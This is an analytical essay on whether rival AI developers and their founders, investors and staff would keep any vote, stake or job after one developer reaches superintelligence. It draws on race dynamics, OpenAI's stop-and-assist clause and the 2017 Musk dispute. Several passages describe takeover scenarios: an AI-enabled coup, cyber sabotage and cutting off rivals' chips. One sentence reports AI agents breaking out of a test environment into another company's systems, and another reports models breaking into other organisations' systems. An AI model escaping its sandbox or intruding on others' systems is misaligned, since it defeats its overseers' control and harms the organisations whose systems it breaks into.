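# Would rival AI developers and their people have a role in governance after one developer reaches superintelligence?

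## What the question asks and what it assumes

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Commentators usually describe this as a race and write mostly about who will win and whether the result will be safe. Fewer ask what happens to the losers. If one company were far ahead, its competitors' chief executives would want to know whether they would have any say in what happens next. Their shareholders would want to know what their shares were still worth, and their researchers whether anybody would need them. No developer has yet won such a race, so every conclusion about the aftermath is an inference.

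It is also uncertain whether any developer will reach superintelligence. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal writes that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving predictably with more data and computing power. Many AI company leaders believe the models will keep improving this way, but other researchers doubt it.

### Winners, losers and what the losers could get

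Here, the winner is the developer that reaches superintelligence first with a lead large enough to matter. A rival developer is a company or project that was building frontier AI but did not get there first. The size of the lead matters because a company that arrives three weeks before everybody else may have won very little. The opposite extreme is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. Whether AI could confer such an advantage is disputed. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that it could as the first of several hidden premises in the argument that the United States must beat China to powerful AI.

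After one developer reaches superintelligence, a rival's people could have a vote, a stake or a job. A vote is a share in decisions, such as a board seat or a veto. A stake is a share in the gains. A job is employment without a vote or a stake. A person can have one without the others, and founders, investors and staff want different ones.

Investors mostly want a financial stake, and they can invest in more than one developer. In late November 2026, the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion, and OpenAI's last private funding round had valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to a newsletter post comparing the two companies (Parekh 2026, *AI*). An investor who owns some of each does reasonably well whichever wins. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* quotes one such investor, who was more worried that a single developer might become dominant at all.

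Founders cannot hedge in this way, since they control one particular company. Some value that control enough to have left OpenAI to start Anthropic, as Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* recalls. Staff have know-how, and another developer can hire them for it. But how much a developer will pay for that know-how depends on how much of the research people still have to do, which by definition is very little once there is a superintelligence.

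### How a lead could turn into dominance

The AI researcher Beren (2026) describes the one-winner strategy in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*. A developer races to build the first self-improving AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work but is a step short of superintelligence). The developer hopes the system will then improve fast enough to pull far ahead of rivals who are only slightly behind, and finally to destroy or cripple them.

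The self-improvement has begun, at least in a weak form. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds METR's range of uncertainty, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and its judgement that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the gain. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that the exact speedup from AI is hard to determine and that, according to METR's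 findings, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

A faster pace does not by itself lengthen a lead in time. Suppose a rival is two months behind on the same path, and research speed doubles for any developer whose AI reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and makes what used to be four months of progress in the two months before the rival gets there. Then the rival speeds up too. It is still two months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. Acceleration therefore gives the leader a growing edge for a fixed period, and to keep the edge for good the leader has to use that period to do something like corner the supply of chips or disable the competition. This is presumably why Beren's account includes crippling the rivals.

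Zvi writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most or all labour, the amount of AI somebody can run becomes a main source of economic power, much as the labour force is now. A developer with the best system and the most computing power could use that edge to earn more, buy more computing power with the earnings and run more copies of its system.

The cyber part is easier to picture because weaker versions exist. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers; in testing, it found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A developer far ahead of everyone else could keep a large stock of such flaws secret, including flaws in its competitors' systems. Segal lists cyberattacks, political influence and exotic new weapons as ways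 a company with superintelligence could seize power. Others discuss this possibility as an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest case for the military part. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a billion superintelligent scientists would leave older militaries hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years". He thinks the advantage would probably hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find the quietest submarines and swarms of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the missiles. None of this hardware exists. His argument also assumes years of development, but developers' current leads are weeks or months, so a winner would need a far larger lead or some way to hold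 everyone else back while it built the drones.

### How close the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Parekh reports that in late November 2026 the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied on it at about 174. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also rates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google is close behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied the previous Claude Fable, the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

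Leads are also short. Epoch AI measured how long each record-holding model stayed on top. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, lasted a median of about seven weeks, and none reached 100 days. These figures somewhat overstate the competition between companies because they track individual models. When OpenAI's o1 took the record in December 2024, it replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, so the company led for 194 days without a break. The count also treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Globaia, which uses the same index, counts only changes from one developer to another and finds 12 since March 2023, or one every three to four months.

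A gap on the index can be converted roughly into time, because the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. In September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a gap of about seven weeks at that rate. The leader also varied by field. Astra was ahead in mathematics, but Fable was ahead in software engineering, 167 to 164, and software engineering matters more directly for speeding up AI research.

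Further back the gaps are wider:

| Who trails the frontier | By how much | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models (anyone can download and run them), January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| The best open-weight model in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
| Chinese models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

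The first row comes from Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), and the last from Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. These gaps may be growing. One estimate in September put the Chinese lag at three to six months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that it could grow to nine because Washington had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American developers had improved their defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

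All these figures describe public models, and the companies have better ones they haven't released. OpenAI published a chart of its models' error in predicting text, where lower is better. Parekh read values from it of about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and about 0.73 for an unreleased internal model. If one developer pulled ahead, the first signs would appear inside the company, and outsiders could keep seeing a tie for some time.

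Several things could narrow the gap between the leading developer and its rivals. Methods leak through distillation and through people who change employers. In the statement that ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish justified Anthropic's redactions partly by saying that publishing the causes of the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which suggests that he thinks others could follow it. Open-weight models give everyone access to capabilities that were recently at the frontier. Governments may also limit the leader's advantage. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a quarrel over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while, Segal notes, the American military was using Anthropic's Claude in operations against Iran. A government that treats a company this way over contract terms is unlikely to do nothing while the same company acquires the means to overrule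 it. The government might then decide what the losing developers get.

The acceleration itself may fall short of forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete unaided with data on real work inside OpenAI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the length of the real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. This does not strictly contradict METR's doubling, since a company can speed up a great deal by handing many short tasks to AI. But the route to dominance depends on AI taking over long tasks.

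### "Then what?"

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, asks those who favour racing what they would do with a lead if they got one. In his example, the United States gets AGI a year or two before China and shows it off. China declares an emergency and starts a crash programme, now knowing that AGI is possible and a good deal about how to build it. The United States has one year of supremacy and millions of AGIs. Gwern asks whether it would destroy the Chinese programmes by hacking them, get the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on mainland China, license the technology to Beijing to buy it off, or enjoy a year of 10% growth while the rival systems come online.

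Gwern complains that the advocates never say what the winner would do. He argues that asking the AGIs for a plan does not help if the winner is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders he thinks should have asked themselves the same question once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb programme. John von Neumann did have an answer, which was to bomb Moscow at once. That might have preserved the American nuclear monopoly, but it was never going to happen.

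In the discussion *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, a commenter disputes Gwern's premises, objecting that he gives a "somewhat lossy" version of his source on Chinese AI, a podcast by Steve Hsu. Hsu reported from Beijing a quiet confidence that nothing the United States did could stop China's rise. This is relevant to whether China would do nothing until it had lost. It does not supply the missing plan, and if anything it suggests the year would be shorter.

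The challenge also applies to companies, and each answer to it has different implications for the losers. A winner that *stops* its rivals has no need to offer them anything. The founders lose the power their companies gave them, the investors lose most of their money, and the staff can apply for new jobs. Companies have no armed forces, so stopping rivals requires either hacking or help from a government, which will have its own views about who should be in charge.

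The obvious way for one company to deal with its rivals is to buy them, though Gwern does not mention this. Buying a rival pays its shareholders in cash or in the winner's shares, and gives at least some of its researchers a job. Its founders get a vote only if they negotiated one while they still had something to sell.

If the winner is *bargaining*, a vote is a natural thing for it to offer. The rival offers to stand down, hand over its chips, or refrain from calling in the government, and the winner offers seats or profits in return. Such a deal requires that the rival still has something the winner needs. The rival must also believe that the winner will keep its promise after that need has passed, a problem studied in formal models of AI races. Last, a winner that *lets the others catch up* gives them no role, and they don't need one from it because they keep their own companies.

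### The view that nobody wins

Many people in the industry expect that last outcome. Axios found them betting that several developers can and should succeed. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, now also sells access to OpenAI's models, and technology executives at several Wall Street banks said they were focused on offering their staff more than one model. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes a historical argument for it. Whoever built computers first did not gain lasting supremacy, and all developed countries have computers today. Similarly, American car policy is not based on winning a "car race" against China. Beren's title calls the corresponding future "AI polytheism", in which many AIs coexist and none rules the rest.

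If this is right, the winner and losers don't need a settlement. Founders keep running their own companies, shareholders keep their shares, and rivals check any one developer, if at all, by existing rather than through a role in its governance.

The figures for late 2026 favour this view, at least among the leading American companies. But they describe a period when AI sped up research by a factor of about two, while the one-winner argument concerns a period when the factor is much larger and a seven-week lag represents far more progress. The history is also less comforting than it looks, because a short lead can be enough if the holder uses it. Astral Codex Ten concedes that America's brief nuclear monopoly was enough to win the Second World War, even though its enemies soon had nuclear weapons of their own.

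## What the developers have promised each other and the public

Before anyone is far ahead, a developer can decide how it would treat its rivals and publish that decision. OpenAI did so in 2018, when it promised to help a competitor under certain conditions. Since then, OpenAI and the other developers have written mostly about power and the public in general, and very little about competitors.

These documents are evidence of what the companies intended when they wrote them, or at least of what they wanted people to believe. A rival that wanted to rely on one would need to know whether the text gives it any rights, who could sue the company, and whether the company can change the text on its own.

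### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Its "Long-term safety" section contains what people now call the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI writes there that it worries the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI therefore commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

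Companies don't usually promise to give up when a competitor is winning. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explained the thinking in a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reprints: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", but to make sure that AGI goes well for the world. (Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the company's plan to restructure.)

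The clause covers only the case in which OpenAI loses to another project. Its staff would then presumably get jobs of some kind, because the winning project would need people to provide the assistance. The agreement between the two would determine whether OpenAI's founders got a vote or its investors got a stake. OpenAI would at least be negotiating from a good position, because it would still have chips, models and researchers that the other project could use.

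If OpenAI wins, the clause on assisting another project offers nothing to people at Anthropic or Google. They have only the Charter's more general commitment to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". A rival's shareholder gets as much from that commitment as any other member of the public. The promise to assist is also one-sided, because the project that OpenAI assists need not have promised OpenAI anything.

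### Whether the trigger has been met

There is a fairly simple argument that OpenAI should already have stopped competing with Anthropic and started assisting it. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC after the company's $110 billion fundraising that AGI was a "near-term thing" and that OpenAI was therefore no longer making deals that end when AGI arrives. Anthropic's best public model was level with OpenAI's in late November 2026. If AGI is near and Anthropic is as close to it as anyone, Anthropic may well have a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. Anthropic also describes itself as a safety-conscious project.

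However, the clause applies only if the other project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, so a tie doesn't trigger it. As long as OpenAI can say that its own chances are as good as Anthropic's, it can keep competing without breaking the clause. The two-year figure is only an example of a trigger. OpenAI also decides which competitors count as value-aligned and safety-conscious. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models, like OpenAI's own, have broken into other organisations' systems, which OpenAI could cite as a reason to exclude those companies. Altman could also dispute how near AGI is. The Daily Star points out that he admits AI still does some things poorly, such as complex reasoning and learning, and that he now prefers to talk about superintelligence.

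The clause therefore has a design flaw, though the argument doesn't prove that OpenAI has broken its promise. OpenAI wrote the clause to prevent a close race, but it doesn't apply in one because nobody is clearly ahead. A developer might also pull far ahead with models it hadn't released, and OpenAI might learn of this only when there was little left to assist with. The clause works best when a rival is visibly ahead by a good margin but still has a lot of work to do. With leads of about seven weeks, that situation may never arise or may last only briefly.

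### Whether the Charter still binds OpenAI

The Charter used to have some contractual force inside OpenAI. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's former commercial arm, which put the company's duty to its mission and the Charter's principles ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The proposal left out both the Charter and the stop-and-assist clause, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

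The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, got the Charter back into OpenAI's restructuring plan. In October 2025, they agreed not to object to a revised plan, under which OpenAI's nonprofit still appoints the corporation's directors. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the two states described the concession differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the corporation will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation must publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the [public benefit corporation] will use to execute the Mission".

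A duty to publish a promise is weaker than a duty to keep it. Not For Private Gain considers that OpenAI has recommitted itself to stop and assist, but that the commitment would legally bind the corporation only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI has not done. That judgement comes from a group that wanted the clause to survive and so had reason to describe its legal force generously.

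The California memorandum is otherwise a real contract. A San Francisco court hears any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to certain changes, including a change of control or mission. It does not have to give notice before editing the Charter. (The "PBC Delaware charter" mentioned in the notice rule is the certificate of incorporation, a different document.) Deleting the stop-and-assist clause might still breach the duty to publish the Charter "as published" on OpenAI's website, depending on whether a court took those words to mean the 2025 text or whatever text OpenAI keeps there.

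None of this gives rivals any rights. The memorandum's terms apply only to its parties, OpenAI and the Attorney General. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". If Anthropic thought that OpenAI owed it assistance, it could write to the two attorneys general and try to persuade one of them.

An attorney general who did agree could make a promising argument that deciding whether to keep racing is a safety decision, because OpenAI put the stop-and-assist clause under long-term safety and justified it by the danger of a race. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and ignore the shareholders' financial interests. If the argument succeeded, the directors could not refuse to stop merely because stopping would cost the shareholders a lot of money.

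It is very unclear whether OpenAI would accept this reading. In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain complained that the company had never publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. Nearly the same people would also be deciding for both the nonprofit and the corporation, since every director of the nonprofit except Zico Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. Kolter chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. He testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and met no pushback. His testimony is some evidence that the committee uses its powers, but delaying a release harms OpenAI far less than handing its work to a competitor would.

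Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by its stop-and-assist commitment, and to explain how it has prepared to honor it. OpenAI hasn't published any preparations it may have made.

### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles to guide OpenAI's work. They do not include the stop-and-assist clause. In the closest passage, Altman expects that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work".

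In the newer statement, OpenAI *expects* to collaborate, whereas in the clause it *committed* to stop. The collaboration could involve a pause, but OpenAI would then go on with its own work, whereas under the clause it would work for somebody else's project. The newer statement also has no trigger, not even a vague one.

Altman went further than the Charter on concentrated power. He wrote that a small handful of companies could end up controlling superintelligence, or people could hold power in a decentralised way, and that the second would be much better. He also wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes "and not just made by AI labs". If OpenAI reached superintelligence first and followed this, it would have to share decisions, but not with its competitors in particular. A council of the five largest AI companies would still leave control with a small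 handful of companies. A rival's founder would have the same claim to a say as any other citizen.

heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggests that critics could read the pledge against concentration as a reaction to political pressure and coming regulation, since OpenAI is itself one of the industry's most powerful companies. That may be right about the motive. But the pledge would be weak whatever the motive, because OpenAI alone can revise it. Altman's fifth principle is adaptability, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out that it explicitly reserves the right to change course. Altman promised only to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change.

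He did not say that the new principles replaced the Charter. OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, including the clause, on 24 June 2026. Three weeks earlier, in its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) had said that the five new principles guided its work. Both sets of principles were thus on its website, but only the Charter contained a promise to a rival. An outsider couldn't tell which set OpenAI would follow if the two conflicted.

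### What happened to another promise about AGI

The day after Altman published the principles, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms that apparently ended a different promise tied to AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces that promise through seven years of announcements. In 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, its largest backer. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI.

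A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which leaked in December 2024, defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits the earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. In February 2026 they said that the definition and the process were unchanged. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a licence through 2032. Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

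This clause was much stronger on paper than stop-and-assist. It was part of a contract, an outside panel was eventually given the job of judging whether it had been triggered, and a large company had an interest in its exact meaning. But the two parties to a contract can always agree to change it. Not For Private Gain notes that under OpenAI's earlier structure, the exclusion of AGI had left open the possibility that the nonprofit would keep AGI off the market altogether if that was best for humanity. The public stood to benefit from that possibility but had no part in the negotiations.

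This is only one case, and the parties may have had good commercial reasons. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to drop that promise, whereas it could drop stop-and-assist without Anthropic's.

### Altman's three outcomes

In the week of 13 October 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the race could end in three ways. The technology site The Information reported the meeting, citing people familiar with it, and other outlets repeated its report, so the account below is at least second-hand.

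The first outcome was an international inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that monitors nuclear energy. It would audit the most powerful systems before release and track computing power use worldwide, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026). OpenAI had publicly proposed such an agency in May 2023, according to Inc. Russia. The agency would depend on the cooperation of countries that build frontier models, including China.

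Altman called the second outcome the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Under this plan, the leading developers would merge or work under one international organisation, similar to the European physics laboratory CERN, that supplied models to its member countries.

The third was the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In it, one developer builds a self-improving AI, becomes far richer than everyone else in the industry and can then "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. The melting need not be literal, since in Infobae's account the company would cut off its rivals' access to chips.

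Altman reportedly favoured the agency. He said of the third outcome, "Obviously I think that one's terrible", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. He said he had included it for completeness. According to Inc. Russia, some staff still took this as a dig at Anthropic, which they associated with Yudkowsky.

The name is a little unfair to Yudkowsky. HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力* explains that he wanted whoever first mastered superintelligence to act decisively to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. His aim was to prevent a catastrophe, while the developer in Altman's version seems mainly to be getting rich. The difference hardly matters to rival companies, which lose their chips in both versions.

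The three outcomes would treat rivals very differently. With an inspection agency, they keep their companies and face the same inspectors as everyone else. In a merged laboratory, their people could have a vote, a stake and a job, depending on how its founders wrote the rules. In the third outcome, they get only what the winner chooses to give them, which may be nothing. The question of what to give the losers hardly comes up in the option Altman is said to prefer, because no single company is far enough ahead.

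His rejection of the third outcome is evidence of how OpenAI's chief executive wants his staff to see him, but it is not a promise to a competitor. He made the remark privately, and OpenAI had not chosen among the three outcomes, although its leaders planned to do so within a year. Inc. Russia reports that he said at the same meeting that OpenAI could not currently risk losing ground to its rivals. A company can sincerely dislike the prospect of one developer dominating and still develop AI as fast as it can, because it believes that if one developer is going to dominate, it should be that developer.

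### What the other developers have published

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it tries to train into its models. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. People who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and some failed because enough people refused. A sufficiently capable AI could remove that obstacle by doing the work of all those people.

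Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether those seeking it use a fair process, remain subject to checks such as courts, elections and a free press, and act openly. Building a better product is a fair process, while fraud, coercion and getting round the law are not. By these standards Claude should refuse to hack a competitor's data centre for Anthropic, but it could presumably help Anthropic outsell that competitor until it went out of business. The standards therefore give rivals some protection against sabotage but none against losing, and they don't entitle rivals to anything from the winner afterwards.

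Unlike a statement of principles, the constitution is something Anthropic trains its models on. If the training works, a model might refuse an order when nobody else could. But Anthropic writes the constitution, does the training and can change both. It also said that the constitution covers only its general-access models and that some specialised models fall outside it. The developer that reached superintelligence first might use its most capable system only internally, and a rival could not tell from the constitution what that system had learned.

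In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, and admitted that this was awkward for him to say as the head of one. Anthropic has since pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, The News International reports. That would give the public a stake in the company, though it would not give one to competitors as such.

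Google DeepMind's most relevant proposal is a CERN for AI, which Hassabis has talked about for around ten years and which Altman named after him. Of all the leaders' ideas, it could give rivals the most. But Hassabis has proposed it as something for governments and developers to build together. He has not committed Google to sharing anything if Google wins and the project hasn't been built.

Meta, xAI and Safe Superintelligence have published less that is relevant to this question. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that he wanted everyone to have a superintelligence of their own, and contrasted this with other companies' wish to direct the technology centrally. He was describing people's use of the technology, which would not in itself give them a vote. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI,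 announced in June 2024 that it had one goal and one product, a safe superintelligence. The founders explained how this would protect their work from commercial pressure, but not what they would do about everyone else once the product existed. xAI's stated mission, to understand the universe, includes no commitment to competitors or their shareholders.

Judged by the same test as OpenAI's Charter, these documents are weaker in two respects. None contains an offer to stop for a rival, and no attorney general has made any of them a condition of a deal. Claude's constitution has the advantage that it might affect what an AI system does, but none of these documents gives a competitor anything to enforce.

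### Promises to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, the developers talked less about what the first to reach superintelligence should do and more about delaying that point. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.) OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

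HK01 reports that in mid-September Altman described the two main risks from advanced AI as humans losing control of it and a few organisations controlling it, and said the world must avoid both. He called for stricter safety protocols and independent evaluations, partly agreeing with Amodei. In October, The Information reported on an effort inside OpenAI called "pacing 2.0". According to a summary quoted in Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development*, OpenAI would set limits on AI systems that can continuously improve themselves and work out when an AI becomes too powerful to develop or release safely.

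If the leading developer slows down enough, its rivals can catch up and stay independent, so a believable promise to pause would help them more than a promised seat on the winner's board. The leader would give up a lot by pausing alone, which is why developers want everyone to slow down together. According to Inc. Russia, Altman complained to his staff that there were few proposals for a speed limit on AI and that hardly any were workable.

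OpenAI has made one promise to stop that doesn't depend on anyone else. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, it is supposed to halt development of a model that reaches the "critical" level in certain fields. It was also supposed to update the framework before any model reached that level, because it had not yet written down the safeguards such a model would need. According to a September report by Not For Private Gain, a critic of OpenAI, the company designated its Astra model critical in cybersecurity while the framework still dated from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August that it would adopt new safeguards, update the framework and slow its training in the meantime, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it needed them.

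In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks this second set, which is narrower than the first. Not For Private Gain lists the promise to stop development at the critical level among the things missing from it. Of the two documents, only the first contains that promise, and OpenAI can rewrite that document at will. Lawyers ordinarily advise companies against promising a regulator more than the law requires, but a rival deciding whether to slow down in response would still be right to give more weight to the second document.

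OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the closest thing to a promise between developers. Infobae expects it to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. It is modelled on FINRA, the private body that regulates stockbrokers in the United States. If it had real powers, each of the three would have some say over the others' conduct while they were still competing to build superintelligence. But Inc. Russia reports that they have not agreed on key questions. Meta and Nvidia oppose the plan, arguing that it would protect the three largest developers from smaller competitors. Both have an interest in saying so, but they may be right, because a developer outside the three could be subject to rules written by its competitors.

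## How developers have behaved when control was at stake

The people who run AI companies have already fought over who would control AGI, and court cases have made much of the evidence public. OpenAI's founders argued about it by email in 2017. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to win independence from Google. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman and talked to Anthropic about a merger. Their conduct in these disputes is better evidence of how they would treat a rival than a statement of principles, because they had something to lose.

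These cases are still weak evidence of what a winner would do, because they involved a small circle of people, often the same ones, whose old friendships and grudges explain some of what happened. Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI partly because he feared Hassabis. Sutskever resisted Musk in 2017 and voted to fire Altman six years later. Amodei left OpenAI, started a competitor, and later discussed a merger with OpenAI's board.

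### The 2017 dispute at OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years to fund a competitor to DeepMind, the London laboratory that Hassabis ran and Google owned. He feared the outcome if a developer he didn't control won. In 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

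By mid-2017 OpenAI needed more money than donors were likely to give. Sutskever, then leading its research, told Musk that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman agreed to set up a for-profit company to raise the money, and then had to decide who would control it.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects their emails, which Musk's lawsuit later put into the court record. In late August, Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, wrote that Brockman and Sutskever could accept Musk having nearly full control at the start. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI, with power over the company spread more widely after two or three years. They also wanted Musk's control to depend on how much time he put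 in. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them to start a company.

In September he proposed detailed terms. His investor group would appoint four directors and the ordinary shareholders three, so he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he said this would change quickly. The board would grow to 12 people and probably to 16, at which point his four seats would give him 25% of the votes. He wrote that he should probably lose if everyone else on a board like that opposed him.

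A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two members of a seven-person board could keep a newcomer out. Musk would have appointed four of the seven, and could have kept his majority for as long as he liked by blocking new directors. Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a guarantee, but these terms left Musk to decide whether to share power.

They came close to accepting anyway. On 20 September, Sutskever sent a message from both of them explaining why they hadn't. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want such control, but he had shown in the negotiation how much control mattered to him, and they feared he would keep it once the company made real progress. They said OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create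 one, so they thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

Musk answered within nine minutes that this was the final straw. He would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

OpenAI (2024) later wrote in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* that Musk "demanded majority equity, absolute control" and the chief executive post. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, and "absolute control" is harsher than anything in his September email. But OpenAI included the emails, so readers can check its account. In a 4 September message, Zilis does describe Musk as fairly immovable on holding 50% to 60% of the equity.

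The "Honest Thoughts" email also explains why Brockman and Sutskever, who cared a great deal about who controlled AGI, almost stopped asking for a guarantee about it. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had driven their decisions: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" An offer of shares from a winner could similarly lead its rivals to stop asking for a guarantee about control.

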